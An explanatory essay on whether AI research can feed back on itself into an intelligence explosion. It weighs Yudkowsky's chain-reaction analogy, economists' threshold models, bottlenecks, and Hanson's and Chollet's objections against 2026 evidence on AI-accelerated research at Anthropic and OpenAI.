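Yudkowsky defends only a qualitative conclusion, that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use its results to speed up their own thinking. He imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours. In about 21 hours, they would experience as much time as passed between Socrates' birth and Turing's death, so it would be odd to expect them to take the usual 18 months to produce their next chip. In the example with factories, though, they would still need nine months.

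### Fast and slow neutrons

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction also depends on delays. In Fermi's 1942 pile, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new neutrons, enough for the reaction to grow about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes. With an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away.

Fermi could control the reaction because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, k was only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and grown 16,000-fold in about a second and a half.

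An AI system that improves its own software can use the improvement almost at once, while one that designs a better chip has to wait for a factory to make it. Yudkowsky uses the term "intelligence explosion" only when the quick improvements alone are enough to keep the process growing.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research. It compares how much a gain in research ability helps later research with how much harder the next gain has become. Gains grow from one generation of models to the next when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. More money or more chips can speed up research without changing this number, so rapid progress does not prove that there is a self-amplifying loop. A loop that has just become self-amplifying may also look like ordinary progress for some time.

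The time needed to develop a new model also limits the process. If the number is 1.5 and each generation takes six months, an extra gain can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, no matter how much research the company does. The number can also fall below 1 again when researchers have used up the ideas in their current approach. Companies can pass the threshold of 1 together even when none has passed it alone. Suppose a gain of 1 at one company leads to a further 0.7 there and 0.4 at a competitor that copies it, and the same holds in reverse. A gain of 1 at either company then leads to a further 1.1 across the two. Burtsev's results are mathematical, and he does not estimate the number for any real company.

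### A case below the condition and a case above it

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists tried to put real figures on the loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They divide it into three links:

1. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

With the number of human researchers and chips held fixed, progress accelerates on its own if a gain passes through all three links and comes back larger than it started.

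For the first link, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which implies that each doubling of efficiency takes about twice as much research as the one before. For the second, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress therefore stays at the same speed only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

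The table shows what happens on either side of that figure if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Extra research effort per ECI point | Research effort after one doubling | Time for successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5 times | 12, 16, 22 and 30 months |
| 20% | 2.3 times | 12, 10.6, 9.3 and 8.2 months |

In the first case, each gain helps with the next, but not enough to offset the rising difficulty. In the second case, progress speeds up with each gain. Even then, the formula takes more than eight years to reach infinity, so passing the threshold does not by itself make progress explosive.

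The 9% is the economists' rough estimate for recent AI. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which its models had gained about 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The economists think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and they conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. But the effect could have been much larger than the average by the end of the period. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

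Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies the effects of very capable AI, has more often argued that the loop could sustain itself. In 2025, he and Tom Houlden forecast how fast AI would progress once it had fully automated AI research. They measured returns by how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, progress accelerates. Their median was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they gave about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in under a year. Cunningham and colleagues set the corresponding figure at 1. The two groups' conclusions differ more than their estimates of returns because Davidson and Houlden start from full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues start from today's partial automation.

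A loop can also pass the threshold briefly and then stall, which the economists call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the total compute needed would fall only by half. The economists also warn that AI could get much better at optimising algorithms while improving slowly at other work, because computers can check an algorithm's speed more easily than they can evaluate a business plan.

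### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so AI systems doing this research might spend much of their time waiting for chips. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments and unreleased models.

The effect on the loop depends on how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Let L be research labour and E the compute for experiments, each starting at 1. Suppose AI raises L to 100 while E stays at 1.

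| How well labour replaces experiments | Formula for research effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | (L + E) / 2 | 50 times |
| Fairly well | √(L × E) | 10 times |
| Poorly | 2 / (1/L + 1/E) | 2 times |
| Not at all | The smaller of L and E | No gain |

In the third row, even an unlimited amount of labour could never more than double research effort.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which row is closest to reality by studying how four AI companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative cost of the two shifted. One version of their analysis suggested that labour can easily replace compute, and the other suggested that it hardly can. The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the leading models. If those models take ten times as much compute to train, a company needs ten times as much compute to run the same number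 of useful experiments. The nine economists' joint paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

Those who expect a fast feedback loop reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Both points are sound, but small experiments can mislead because some methods work well only in small models. Yudkowsky argues more broadly that an intelligent system will look for ways around an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium bricks will not try to push the control rod back out. His argument is a reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, but it doesn't show that a way around them exists.

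People, like factories, can be a bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. According to The Decoder, human review of that code has become the new bottleneck.

AI may also run out of easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives some idea of how much work the harder improvements take. Contestants have made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the full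 speed-up took about 5,600 hours. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions.

Better AI can also bring in money for more chips, which removes part of the bottleneck. This feedback loop is slower because it depends on customers, investors and factories, much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor.

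### Hanson on growth and Chollet on environments

Robin Hanson agrees that machines could speed up growth enormously, but he expects this to happen across the whole economy. By his account, human output doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years in farming societies, and every 15 years in industrial ones. The two transitions sped up growth about 250-fold and 70-fold. Another change on that scale would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

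No single tribe or factory town took over the world in the earlier transitions, because others copied its methods or traded with it. As Yudkowsky describes Hanson's view, one AI system would likewise be a tiny part of an economy of billions of people, and its work on improving itself would add little to everyone else's research. The rate of growth matters more than whether it is exponential. A post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

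Yudkowsky answers that farmers and factory owners could not spend their profits on bigger brains or faster neurons, so all this growth came from minds of roughly constant ability. Economists call a similar objection the Lucas critique, which holds that a past pattern may not continue if its causes change. That is a good reason not to predict a date or a speed from Hanson's series, which in any case contains only two transitions. It is a weaker answer to his point about copying. Several companies released reasoning models within a year of OpenAI's first one, so an AI company may find it hard to keep an advantage to itself.

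In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet questions whether a better brain can achieve much on its own, arguing that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not keep the animal alive, and a child who grows up without human contact does not learn engineering. In his view, most of our abilities depend on books, tools and institutions, which a single clever machine could not quickly replace. He adds that science already improves its own tools, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace while the resources going into it grow exponentially.

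The octopus and the isolated child show that intelligence needs an environment, but the brain still makes a large difference. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son. Gua did better than the boy at some early tasks but never learned to speak. Today's AI systems already have much of what Chollet thought a lone machine would lack, because companies train them on human writing and give them software tools and colleagues. His observation about science is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that rising difficulty can cancel out very large increases in effort.

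### How much has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, with people supervising. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their judgement could affect the result. The figures also measure Claude's share of the work rather than its share of the progress, and many routine tasks may matter less than one good idea.

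Anthropic also said that month that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's published August report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

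Between August and October, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. It published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help as it was before October 2025, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.6.

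The result depends a good deal on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

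METR also counted models that Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, says these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including them helps explain why METR found an acceleration even though the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers and that progress may have been unusually slow in its comparison period.

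Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing that evidence would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to the timing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment and had the right to disclose when Anthropic removed something important, so its report is better evidence than the company's own statements. But readers have to trust METR's judgement about data they can't see.

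Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, where users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier staff survey, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and question framing. Its 2025 experiment showed that such answers can be unreliable, as experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

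Even if the 12-fold figure is accurate, it is compatible with METR's estimate. If AI speeds up two fifths of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes about 1.6 times as fast.

None of this shows that the loop has passed the economists' threshold. Suppose the staff's answers are accurate, from fourfold in April to 12-fold in October. If Anthropic's models gained seven ECI points in those six months, about the normal rate for the industry, research effort rose by 17% per point, just above the threshold. If they gained 14 points, twice that rate, it rose by only 8% per point, which is below the threshold. We would need much better measurements of both productivity and capability to tell whether the company has passed it. METR saw no major bottleneck to further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it said it was not confident about this. *Recursive Self-Improvement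 in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the published experiments and finds that AI systems can sometimes improve the way they produce later improvements, but that nobody has yet shown them doing so at a reliably accelerating pace.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at research tasks inside the company. The writer Ramez Naam looked at the figures in September, saw little change, and asked where the intelligence explosion was. OpenAI published a longer series on 18 November, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) summarises. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

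Agents' results also vary with the type of work. They complete 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. In October, the average researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. This suggests that researchers find the agents useful, though they don't pay for them themselves.

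Longer projects would better test whether AI can keep speeding up AI research. In September more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. OpenAI's agents still fail at about two thirds of the tasks that take a person four to eight hours, so this forecast depends on rapid improvement continuing for almost two more years.

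OpenAI also asked its researchers who had the main ideas behind its models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pre-training team credited all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some members of that team said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams working on later training and safety monitoring still credited every idea they named to people. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep this advantage for long.
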